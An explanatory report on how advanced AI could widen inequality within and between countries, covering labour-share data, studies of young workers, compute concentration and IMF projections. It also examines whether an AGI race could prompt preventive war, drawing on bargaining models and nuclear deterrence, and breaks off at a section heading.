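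The rich and the poor hold different assets. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and a cheap house in Kansas City can't be used to build or run robots. Many AI startups are still private, so small investors cannot buy their shares directly. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that after full automation the Gini coefficient for income might be around 0.95, and that it could keep rising because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Their figure is a rough guess about a distant economy, and it assumes that governments do nothing to reduce inequality. But share ownership is already concentrated, so even a modest shift of income from wages to profits would favour the people who own shares.

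Automation may also raise the return on wealth. In standard models, people respond to a high return by saving more until it falls back to a fixed level, so in the long run workers get the gains from automation. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) instead assumes that families sometimes lose their fortunes, which keeps the return above that level by an amount proportional to capital's net share of income. If automation raised that share from 30% to 45%, this extra return would grow by half, and those who were already wealthy would pull further ahead.

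A lack of competition could also widen inequality. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a service from 100 to 40. If many firms offer it, competition pushes the price towards 40 and customers get most of the gain. A company with no serious rival might charge 90 and keep 50 as profit. Research reviewed by Ruan links AI investment to higher sales and more new products, with the growth mainly in larger firms. High profits may not last. Korinek and Suh expect compute to earn very high returns only until there is enough of it. Jason Draho, an investment strategist at the bank UBS, thinks very profitable technology companies such as Nvidia could face more competition in the coming years, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. But even if a monopoly is temporary, its owners can stay rich by investing the profits elsewhere.

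### Winners and losers among workers

Wages could become more unequal even if their total did not fall. Korinek and Suh model workers who differ in how easily machines can replace them, and find that a shrinking group of superstars may earn ever more while automation devalues most other people's work.

Early studies of generative AI suggested that it could narrow gaps between workers in the same job. *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, 2023) gave writing tasks to 453 professionals and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time and produced work that graders rated 18% better, and the weaker writers improved most. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) followed more than 5,000 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant.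 The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Inexperienced agents gained much more, while the best became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. The assistant was trained on good agents' conversations, so it probably passed on to novices what their best colleagues already knew.

These are good studies of narrow tasks over short periods. As Ruan observes, they cannot show how workers, firms and customers eventually divide the gain. A company whose novices have become nearly as good as its veterans might pay the two groups more equally. It might also decide that it needs fewer novices, and an experiment on people who already have jobs would not measure the effect on those who were never hired.

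Entry-level jobs provide wages and also prepare people for better jobs. Brookings, an American think tank, counts nearly 11 million workers in AI-exposed "gateway" jobs, which have historically led to better-paid work. Almost half of the routes from gateway jobs to higher-paying ones are highly exposed to AI. An employer that stops training beginners saves money at once. The resulting shortage of experienced staff comes years later and also affects its competitors, so each firm can hope that others will do the training.

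In *Workforce in motion*, a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) think the US could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But more than 70% of the declining employment could be in the two lowest-paid fifths of the workforce, and about 60% of the growing employment in the two highest-paid. Only about one in seven of the workers who have to change jobs could do so with little or no retraining.

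### Evidence from employment and wages

Payroll records provide some of the most detailed evidence on young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data on millions of Americans from the payroll company ADP. In August 2026 they extended the study to cover data through June of that year. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, roughly how much of the work AI could do or help with, and compared 22-to-25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations with people of the same age in the other three fifths.

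Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% among young workers more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% among those less exposed. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other group. In data to July 2025, this gap was 15%. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses. Base pay has changed little so far.

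Several details are consistent with AI being a cause. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Employment fell mainly where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it to assist workers. Young people lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on knowledge learned through practice. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or control for higher interest rates and remote work.

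But they do not claim to have measured AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show smaller gaps than ADP's records. When they adjust for each firm's overall hiring, the results depend more on the exact method. The comparison can also exaggerate the number of lost jobs. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and becomes a teaching assistant instead, employment falls in one group and rises in the other, although nobody is out of work. AI probably explains some of the 19%, but the study cannot show how much.

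The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that promotes retraining, made a broader and cruder estimate. They projected the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment forward and compared it with actual employment. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than the trend predicted. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

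The estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued. Higher interest rates may have discouraged hiring, and companies that overhired during the pandemic would have hired few people afterwards with or without AI. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the first job losses in these sectors to late 2022, when generative AI was too new to have caused much of the decline. Comparing job postings is more informative. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This correlation may not be due to AI, since those industries may have hired unusually many beginners in 2021.

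Having fewer office jobs does not necessarily make wages more unequal, because many office workers earn more than average. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal described the job market as one of the best in years for Americans without college degrees, according to the press coverage listed in Burning Glass Institute's *In the news*. If AI mainly held back well-paid professionals, the gap between them and other workers could narrow while the gap between workers and owners widened.

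The US labour share has fallen since its peak of about 58% in 1970. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and Hindustan Times reports that the year is on track to be the first below half since records began in 1929. A measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York is higher but also fell, from 57.7% in early 2020 to 54.1% in early 2026, according to CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy*. The level depends partly on definitions. Official statistics count the earnings of many partners in law firms and hedge funds as profit, though much of that money is arguably payment for work.

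Much of the decline since 1970 came before generative AI existed. Economists blame cheaper computers, imports, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the growth of a few very productive companies. AI may have contributed to the recent fall without replacing many workers. Building data centres has brought enormous profits to technology companies, which employ few people for their size. Over the past year, information technology firms earned about 30% of all profits in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, compared with less than 20% before the pandemic. Alphabet, which owns Google, earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many employees. Part of this shift might reverse if the building boom ended. Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, suggests a more direct effect: AI may be taking over tasks that highly paid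 people used to do, so that some of them end up in lower-paid jobs.

Evidence from Denmark is less alarming. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that workers there adopted chatbots quickly, but that the effects on their earnings and recorded hours were small in the first years. They studied an earlier period, when AI was weaker, so their findings are better evidence of how fast adjustment happens than of where it will end.

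### Slow adoption and cheap services

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast this happens. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. An AI system may find a promising drug in a week, but the clinical trials still take years. A bank that wants to automate its lending has to clean up its records, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

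Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. AI's successes in mathematics fit this distinction, since a computer can check a proof. Much ordinary work is harder to check, and a manager may not learn for years whether a plan or a hiring decision was good.

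Slow adoption of AI would help workers. In Korinek and Suh's model, it gives investment time to catch up with automation. Older workers can also retire, and younger ones can choose different careers. But slow adoption does less to limit wealth inequality. Share prices rise as soon as investors expect future profits, so shareholders can become much richer years before most offices adopt AI. If adoption is uneven, the few firms that reorganise first might also take customers from the rest.

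Cheaper services are another reason for hope. Suppose a family with an income of $30,000 spends $3,000 a year on tutoring, tax advice and legal help, and AI then provides all three almost free. The family can buy about 11% more of other things on the same income. Families that could never afford a lawyer would also benefit, though this may not appear in income statistics. As Ruan points out, the price of a digital service can approach zero even if its benefit is immense. Rules can prevent such gains, which is why Kapoor and colleagues criticise bans on AI legal advice. But housing takes up a large part of a poor family's budget, and AI cannot make more land where people want to live.

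### If machines could do all the work

Kapoor and colleagues write mainly about how fast the change will happen, while Trammell and Patel write about where it ends and make no claim about when, so they could both be right. The real disagreement is over whether there will always be some necessary work that only people can do, or that customers want people to do. If such work remains, AI could even increase labour's share of income, because machine work would become abundant and cheap and people would spend more of their money on the scarce human part. Otherwise, Korinek and Suh expect wages to collapse, and Trammell and Patel expect capital's share of income to approach 100%.

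How a bottleneck affects workers depends on what is scarce. A shortage of human skill raises wages, while a shortage of land, energy or minerals benefits the owners of those resources instead of workers. Korinek and Suh find that such fixed resources can slow growth and make the fall in wages worse. Physical limits on AI should therefore reassure workers only when human labour can help to overcome them.

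Current AI still needs people for much physical and open-ended work, so evidence from 2026 cannot settle whether human labour will remain necessary. But inequality could increase a lot well before that changes. Trammell and Ho (2026) note in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that if a much larger share of income went to owners of capital, inequality would tend to widen even if many well-paid jobs remained. A country could have nearly full employment and rising wages and still become far more unequal, unless taxes or wider ownership spread the income from capital.

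## How could AI widen the gap between countries?

Taxes can spread the gains from AI more easily within a country than across borders. If a machine in Ohio replaces a worker in Bangladesh, the Bangladeshi government cannot tax the machine's owner, and the US government has little reason to send money abroad. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI could therefore make whole countries poorer while making the world richer.

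### When cheap labour loses its value

South Korea, Taiwan and later China grew rich by making simple goods cheaply for foreign customers and then moving to more complex ones. Half a century ago, foreign advisers told South Korea to specialise in rice, but it promoted industry instead because no country had ever become rich by growing rice. Exports brought jobs, tax revenue and foreign currency, and local firms learned to run modern factories.

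If a machine in Ohio can sew a shirt as cheaply as a worker in Dhaka, a clothing company has less reason to buy from Dhaka. Korinek and Stiglitz think China has changed enough to gain from AI. Many African countries have not industrialised, and their working-age populations are growing quickly, so they need factory jobs most.

The damage comes through a country's terms of trade, the price of what it sells relative to the price of what it buys. In the model, the world produces output *Y* from capital *K* and labour *L*:

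*Y* = *K*<sup>α</sup> *L*<sup>1−α</sup>

Here α is capital's share of income and 1 − α is the labour share. A poor country owns no capital, so it sells simple goods made by its workers and buys what it consumes from abroad. Its terms of trade are then the same as the wage, (1 − α)*Y*/*L*. Automation raises α. This increases output, which pushes wages up, but gives labour a smaller share, which pushes them down. For a small rise in α, wages fall if

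*K*/*L* < *e*<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

Suppose automation raises α from 0.4 to 0.5. The model then gives these results for two different amounts of capital per worker:

| Capital per worker (model units) | World output | Wages, and so the poor country's income |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +12% | −7% |
| 8 | +23% | +3% |

AI that saves labour benefits everyone when capital is so plentiful that labour is the bottleneck. If capital is less plentiful, a country that depends on labour for its income loses. In the first row of the table, a country would need to own about a quarter of the world's average capital per worker to break even.

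These results apply in the short run, before investment catches up with automation. Korinek and Stiglitz show that workers normally gain in the long run if labour is the only thing in the economy that people cannot accumulate. But if land or minerals are scarce enough, their owners may take all the gains and more. The model proves that a country can lose from automation, but not that any particular country will, because nobody can measure capital per worker in the model's units and compare it with the threshold.

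Some evidence suggests that automation in a rich country can hurt workers in a poorer one. In *Robots and Reshoring* (2020), Marius Faber found that employment grew less in the parts of Mexico whose exports competed most with American robots. He compared regions with one another, so his results cannot show whether Mexico as a whole became poorer.

Countries that export raw materials face a similar risk if AI helps industry use less of them. Korinek and Stiglitz expected in 2021 that AI would probably reduce demand for energy and natural resources overall. That looks less likely now, because the world's AI compute has more than tripled every year since 2022, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). Oil exporters might fare very differently from copper exporters.

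### Profits, taxes and dependence

An AI system costs a great deal to develop and very little to copy, so one company can serve customers everywhere. Its users also supply data that help improve it. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that these advantages could produce "superstar countries" that collect most of the profits. Poorer countries might also find it harder to catch up because companies keep much of what they know about AI secret. Governments paid for much of the research behind earlier technologies and made it public.

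A country that catches up in AI technology may still not share in the profits. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that leading Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind American ones, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Yet China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI.

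Suppose an insurer in Nairobi pays its clerks $500,000 a year and replaces them with an American AI service that costs $200,000. The insurer saves $300,000, the clerks lose $500,000, and $200,000 leaves Kenya. The country as a whole is worse off unless the clerks find other work worth more than $200,000 a year. The government also loses the tax on the clerks' wages. It can tax the insurer's extra profit and its payments for the service, but most tax treaties would prevent it from taxing the AI company's profit unless the company had an office or other fixed base in Kenya.

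A country that relies on a foreign supplier also risks being cut off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them after Nayara went to court. A country whose hospitals and tax offices ran on foreign AI would have much more to lose from a similar suspension. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect poorer countries to face growing pressure to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. India may have more bargaining power than most, because it is OpenAI's second-largest market.

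### Who has the compute

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the US, about 10% in China, and the remaining 18% in all other countries combined. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures almost every leading AI chip.

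Even China is far behind the US in computing capacity. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese centre's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which analysts use as a unit, and its cost at $6.4 billion. Its capacity might reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

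The researchers measured the site's cooling equipment on satellite images, worked out how much power it could support, and then estimated how many chips Huawei had installed. Each step could introduce an error, but the errors seem unlikely to be large enough to explain a fourteenfold gap. China has plenty of electricity, and its main problem is a shortage of good chips. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of power, so a Chinese data centre with the same power supply would have only about 40% of the compute.

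American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, are part of the reason China has less AI compute than the United States. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory chips. Since January the US government has considered applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than the H100, under certain conditions. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

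The controls also don't fully cut off China's access to AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate is about a third of China's total. Chinese companies can generally rent chips in other countries without breaking the rules.

US export controls on advanced chips are mainly meant to limit China's military power, but they can also affect other countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy. The Trump administration dropped the plan in May, before it took effect. A country can use AI without its own data centres, but it will find it harder to build an AI industry, and its access to AI will depend on decisions made in other countries.

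### Estimates of the income gap

The most detailed estimates come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, simulated how much AI would add to each region's economic output over ten years:

| Region | Large productivity gains | Small productivity gains |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies outside Europe's main group | 4.7% | 1.6% |
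| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies, mainly Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Other emerging economies, mainly in Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Cerutti and colleagues estimate each region's productivity gain by multiplying three factors: exposure, preparedness, and access to chips and data. Exposure is the share of jobs that AI could affect most, about 60% in advanced economies and 26% in low-income ones. Preparedness, which covers internet infrastructure, skills and laws, is more than twice as high in advanced economies. Access is the same everywhere in the main scenarios. When they halve it for low-income countries and for emerging economies other than China, those countries' gains fall by about one percentage point on average, and the US gains more than three times as much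 as low-income countries. Better preparedness narrows the gap but does not close it.

These differences are smaller than they may look. If Americans are now ten times as rich as people in some low-income country, the larger gains would make them about 10.3 times as rich after a decade. If the poorer country were otherwise growing one percentage point a year faster than the US, AI would slow its catching up, but the ratio would still fall, to 9.3 instead of 9.1.

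But these simulations do not test the argument of Korinek and Stiglitz. They treat AI as a rise in productivity everywhere and leave out unemployment and the replacement of workers. They also assume that no company has foreign owners, so profits earned in a poor country stay there. The dollar even loses some value against poorer countries' currencies in the simulations, because AI makes American services such as health care cheaper. The assumed gains are modest too, at most 4.3% in US productivity over ten years. An earlier IMF model, presented by Cristian Alonso and colleagues in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2022), did include robots that replace unskilled workers. In that model, investment could move to rich countries, which have more robots, and output in developing countries could fall for a time.

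The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) gives a stronger warning in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), which describes countries that are slow to adopt AI but already vulnerable to the disruption it causes. The title refers to the Industrial Revolution, which left much of the world far behind Europe and North America. According to Arise News, Philip Schellekens, UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, told reporters that AI was beginning an era of rising inequality between countries after 50 years of convergence. But in a presentation of the report, also titled *The Next Great Divergence*, Schellekens (2025) urges caution about forecasts, recalling that Thomas Edison expected films to make books obsolete. Most experts in CFR's survey also expected the gains to be shared unevenly.

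AI adoption is already very uneven. UNDP counts 1.2 billion AI users, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. But more than 80% of the world's people live in those countries, so a person there is only about half as likely to use AI as a person elsewhere. In some rich countries, two-thirds of people use AI, compared with around 5% in many low-income ones. Two billion people have no internet access at all, according to *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026).

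### The case for convergence

Poorer countries may not need to build the best models if they can use good ones cheaply. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run and adapt them. A government can keep using such a model even if its developer goes bankrupt or a foreign state objects. Some of these models are also small. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. It is also encouraging that Chinese models are only a short time behind American ones, even though the US has about 16 times as much compute for training. Most countries have far fewer engineers and far less money than China, but they can use the models that many Chinese developers give away.

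AI could be especially useful where experts are scarce. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) followed nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI assistant checking their decisions made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. However, patients did not report significantly better recoveries. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, also helped to run the study. AI business advice has had less consistent effects. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis and colleagues, 2023) reported that giving Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser made no difference on average. Those who had been doing well improved, while those who had been struggling did worse.

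Countries can sometimes skip a stage of development, which economists call leapfrogging. When the mobile payment service M-Pesa began in 2007, it let Kenyans save and send money by phone, though many had no bank account. Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (2016) that it had lifted 2% of Kenyan households out of poverty. In the Indian state of Kerala, mobile phones let fishermen find out which markets were short of fish while still at sea. Robert Jensen found in *The Digital Provide* (2007) that their profits rose by 8% while prices for customers fell by 4%.

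These are good reasons to expect AI to help many people in poor countries, but weaker evidence that it will narrow the gap, because people in rich countries will have the same tools, usually sooner. Phones also did not replace the garment workers who bought them, whereas AI might replace some workers. Most of the customer support agents in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues worked in the Philippines. The AI assistant made them more productive, but a better version might answer the calls without them. Korinek and Stiglitz accept that innovation can increase the demand for labour, as the microscope did, but see no guarantee that AI companies in rich countries will choose to develop that kind of innovation.

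### How to tell which is happening

The number of AI users in poor countries will probably rise whether the income gap between countries narrows or widens, so it is a poor guide to which is happening. The prices and volumes of labour-intensive exports are more informative. If Korinek and Stiglitz are right, exports such as Bangladeshi clothes and Philippine call-centre services should buy fewer imports, employment in those industries should shrink, and companies should build more of their new factories in rich countries. If AI is helping poorer countries catch up, their firms should become more productive, and the workers those firms no longer need should find jobs that pay about as well.

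Tariffs and competition from China could depress exports as well as AI, so it would help if economists compared industries within one country that differ in how much of their work AI can automate. They should also compare a country's domestic output with its national income, which leaves out profits that go to foreign owners. If output grew much faster than income, AI could be making the country more productive without making its people much richer.

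Poorer countries will have a better chance of catching up if open-weight models stay only a few months behind the best models and the cost of running them keeps falling. The gap between countries is more likely to widen if companies stop releasing open-weight models, or if the best models need more compute than poor countries can afford. A few years of progress would not guarantee that poor countries keep catching up. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise for most of the period of automation before they collapse, and the same could happen to the wages of export workers in poor countries.

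## Could a race for advanced AI lead to a war between great powers?

Competition over AI could most directly cause a war between great powers by leading one of them to start a preventive war, which a state begins for fear that its rival will be stronger later. If AI were widening the gap between the United States and China, China could try to stop this by force, an option that a country such as Bangladesh does not have. The United States could do the same if China took the lead. Several specialists who have studied the danger think such a war is unlikely, but their reasons would be weaker if governments came to believe that the first country with superintelligence could dominate all the others.

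### Why states fight when both would gain from a settlement

The usual starting point is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) by James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University. It examines why states sometimes fail to reach a settlement, even though fighting is destructive and both sides could gain by avoiding it. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 40 to each side on average, so any division that gives both more than 40 leaves both better off.

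One reason states go to war instead of settling is that they hide information. Suppose a state has an 80% chance of winning, and expects fighting to bring losses worth 10% of what is in dispute. It should refuse any offer below 70%, but a rival that believes the odds are even may offer only 45%. The stronger state can say that it is stronger, but the rival can't rely on this, because a weak state would say the same. AI could make such mistakes more common. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers. The rival could hardly prove its advantage, because revealing a way into a network lets the other side close it.

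The other main reason is that a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise once it is stronger, which is known as the commitment problem. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large and rapid shift in power can cause a war even when each side knows everything about the other.

Suppose two states, A and B, divide 100 in each of six periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes everything in all six. Each side has an even chance of winning, and the war costs each of them 10, so B can expect 300 − 10 = 290 from fighting at once. But A is about to acquire a powerful new technology that will cut B's chance of winning to 20% from the second period on. War would then be worth 20% of the remaining 500, minus 10, to B, which is 90, so A would have no reason to give B more than 90 over those five periods. Even if A hands over all 100 in the first period,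 peace gives B no more than 190, so B fights in the first period.

Both sides could have done better without a war. If A gave B everything in the first period and 38 in each later one, B would get 290, as much as it expects from war, and A would get 310, 20 more than it expects from war. If B got slightly more than 38 in each later period, both would prefer peace. But B has no reason to believe A would keep such a promise. In the second period A could cut B's share from 38 to 18 without provoking a war, and would gain 100 by the end.

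Small changes to the example can restore peace, though not always the changes one might expect:

| Case | Value to B of war now | Most that B can get from peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 290 | 190 | War |
| War costs B 100 | 200 | 100 | War |
| War costs B 210 | 90 | 100 | Peace |
| There are only two periods | 90 | 110 | Peace |
| B's chance falls in equal steps, reaching 20% in the sixth period | 290 | 310 | Peace |
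| B sees only a 20% probability that its chance will fall | 290 | 310 | Peace |

War would have to cost B more than 200 to prevent it from fighting. Making war ten times as costly for B is not enough, because a higher cost also weakens B's threat to fight later, so A can offer B even less. Peace also holds if A's advantage is brief or arrives slowly, or if B thinks it will probably never arrive. In this example, B fights only if it sees more than a one-in-three chance of the shift. The example assumes that a war settles everything permanently. A raid that only delayed A's technology by a year or two would be worth much less to B.

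Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why advanced AI would make a promise like A's especially hard to believe. States often back their promises with something they would lose by breaking them, such as their reputation. If AI gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage, it might gain far more than it lost by breaking its word. Its intentions could also change, because a later president might want different things, or the same president might want more once it became easy to get. Patell and Guest think a credible promise would be very difficult if rivals were certain that the US would gain this advantage, but more feasible if they were unsure.

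In the example, A needs to promise a share of the proceeds. Benefit sharing between countries might therefore help prevent a war as well as reduce inequality, if somebody could make the promise binding.

### When would a government attack a rival's AI programme?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. They ask what would follow politically if progress towards AGI continued quickly, without trying to predict whether it will arrive. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, quotes their framework's four variables: the expected shift in power, how well preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

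Pressure to attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think these changes will come quickly and the first country to build it will keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that has fallen behind has time to catch up. The evidence on how long a lead would last is mixed. Leading Chinese models are only about six months behind American ones, so an American monopoly on AGI might be short. But the United States has far more compute, and AI now speeds up AI research, so a six-month lead could come to mean a much larger difference in ability than it does today.

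The second variable, whether an attack would work, depends on what it could destroy. Data centres are large and hard to hide, but engineers can copy a trained model to another site, and bombing a building does not erase what its staff know. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection, Karl Mueller lists missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage, coercive threats and the assassination of researchers as forms of force. Some of these cost so little that a government might try them even with a small chance of success. It might also hope to escape retaliation, since the victim of a faulty software update may never learn who caused the fault. A race for AGI could therefore lead to a lot of sabotage without a war, although a government that traced such an attack might respond with greater force.

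Missile strikes on the territory of the United States or China would be far more dangerous, because both have nuclear weapons. A government might accept that risk if it was convinced that the two countries would go to war anyway, for instance over Taiwan. Mueller suggests that China might have a good reason not to attack at all. It could let American companies do the difficult research, copy the results, and try to put them to use first. An attack would then destroy what China hoped to copy.

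Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A revised version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The attacker in the worked example is the side without the new technology, but a state that had AGI first would also lose power relative to its rivals when they acquired it. If AGI had already improved its weapons and defences, the state might also suffer fewer losses if it attacked.

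The history of nuclear weapons mostly supports the low estimate. The United States had a monopoly on them from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered destroying China's nuclear programme but decided against it. Israel did bomb a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

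Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) that states were more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or consider attacking it, if they had previously fought that country, if that country was highly autocratic, and if the two had conflicting foreign policies. An American government could see all three conditions in China, but the study covers attacks on countries without nuclear weapons, and China has them. The record is therefore somewhat reassuring about great powers, but much less so about smaller countries that try to build advanced AI against the wishes of a nuclear power.

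Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash's estimate at the low end of a very wide range. Proponents of MAIM, a form of deterrence by sabotage, are at the high end because they think rivals would respond to any bid for AI dominance with preventive attacks. The disagreement is partly about how much damage a nuclear-armed country could still do after losing the race.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

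Thirty years after his paper on the causes of war, Fearon argued that AGI would probably not undo the effects of nuclear weapons. Before these weapons existed, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do much harm to the enemy's cities. Now North Korea, with about 7% as many people as the United States, can deter an invasion because it might destroy a few cities in return. America's far larger economy and arsenal do not change this, and Fearon sees no reason why an economy made even larger by AGI would change it.

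To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a country with AGI would need to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or intercept any that survived. Those weapons might be in submarines, on lorries that keep moving, on aircraft and in deep bunkers. Suppose the rival had 300 weapons and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The attacker would have only about a 5% chance of destroying them all, and on average three would survive. AGI might improve the odds for each weapon, but Fearon doubts that it could reliably estimate the odds for the whole operation, because nobody can rehearse an attack with thousands of uncertain steps.

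Missile defence would face similar difficulties. Attackers can add decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably, and they can deliver a bomb without a missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop. A desperate government might smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance.

A cyberattack is a more serious problem for this argument than a missile strike, because one fault in a command system could disable many weapons at once. Fearon replies that states can disconnect these systems from outside networks, and that the disruption would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. He admits he has no answer to an AGI that could control generals' minds. But he warns against imagining a technology with no limits, because no policy could protect anyone from it.

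In the worked example, nuclear weapons make war so destructive that B would probably rather accept decline. They also limit that decline, because A cannot take what B would risk a nuclear war to keep. If Fearon is right, the losses that states might fight a preventive war to avoid and the gains they might race to win are both much smaller than they seem. He expects AGI to do more harm by helping small groups make biological and chemical weapons than by causing a war between great powers.

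His argument applies best to a country's survival. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, or help either side seize territory that the other would not risk nuclear war over. He also accepts that AGI could temporarily weaken a rival's nuclear forces, and that restoring them could be expensive and dangerous.

Two other analyses also doubt that the first country to build advanced AI would gain a decisive advantage. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the military value of being first is easy to overstate, because enemies adapt and even a perfect plan would meet the ordinary difficulties of a major war. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, notes that if AI took months or years to progress to superintelligence, China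 would probably have time to notice and respond. A sudden breakthrough might not leave enough time. Having time to respond could either help or harm peace, because China could use it to protect its nuclear forces or to attack American data centres.

### Uncertainty, speed and mistaken beliefs

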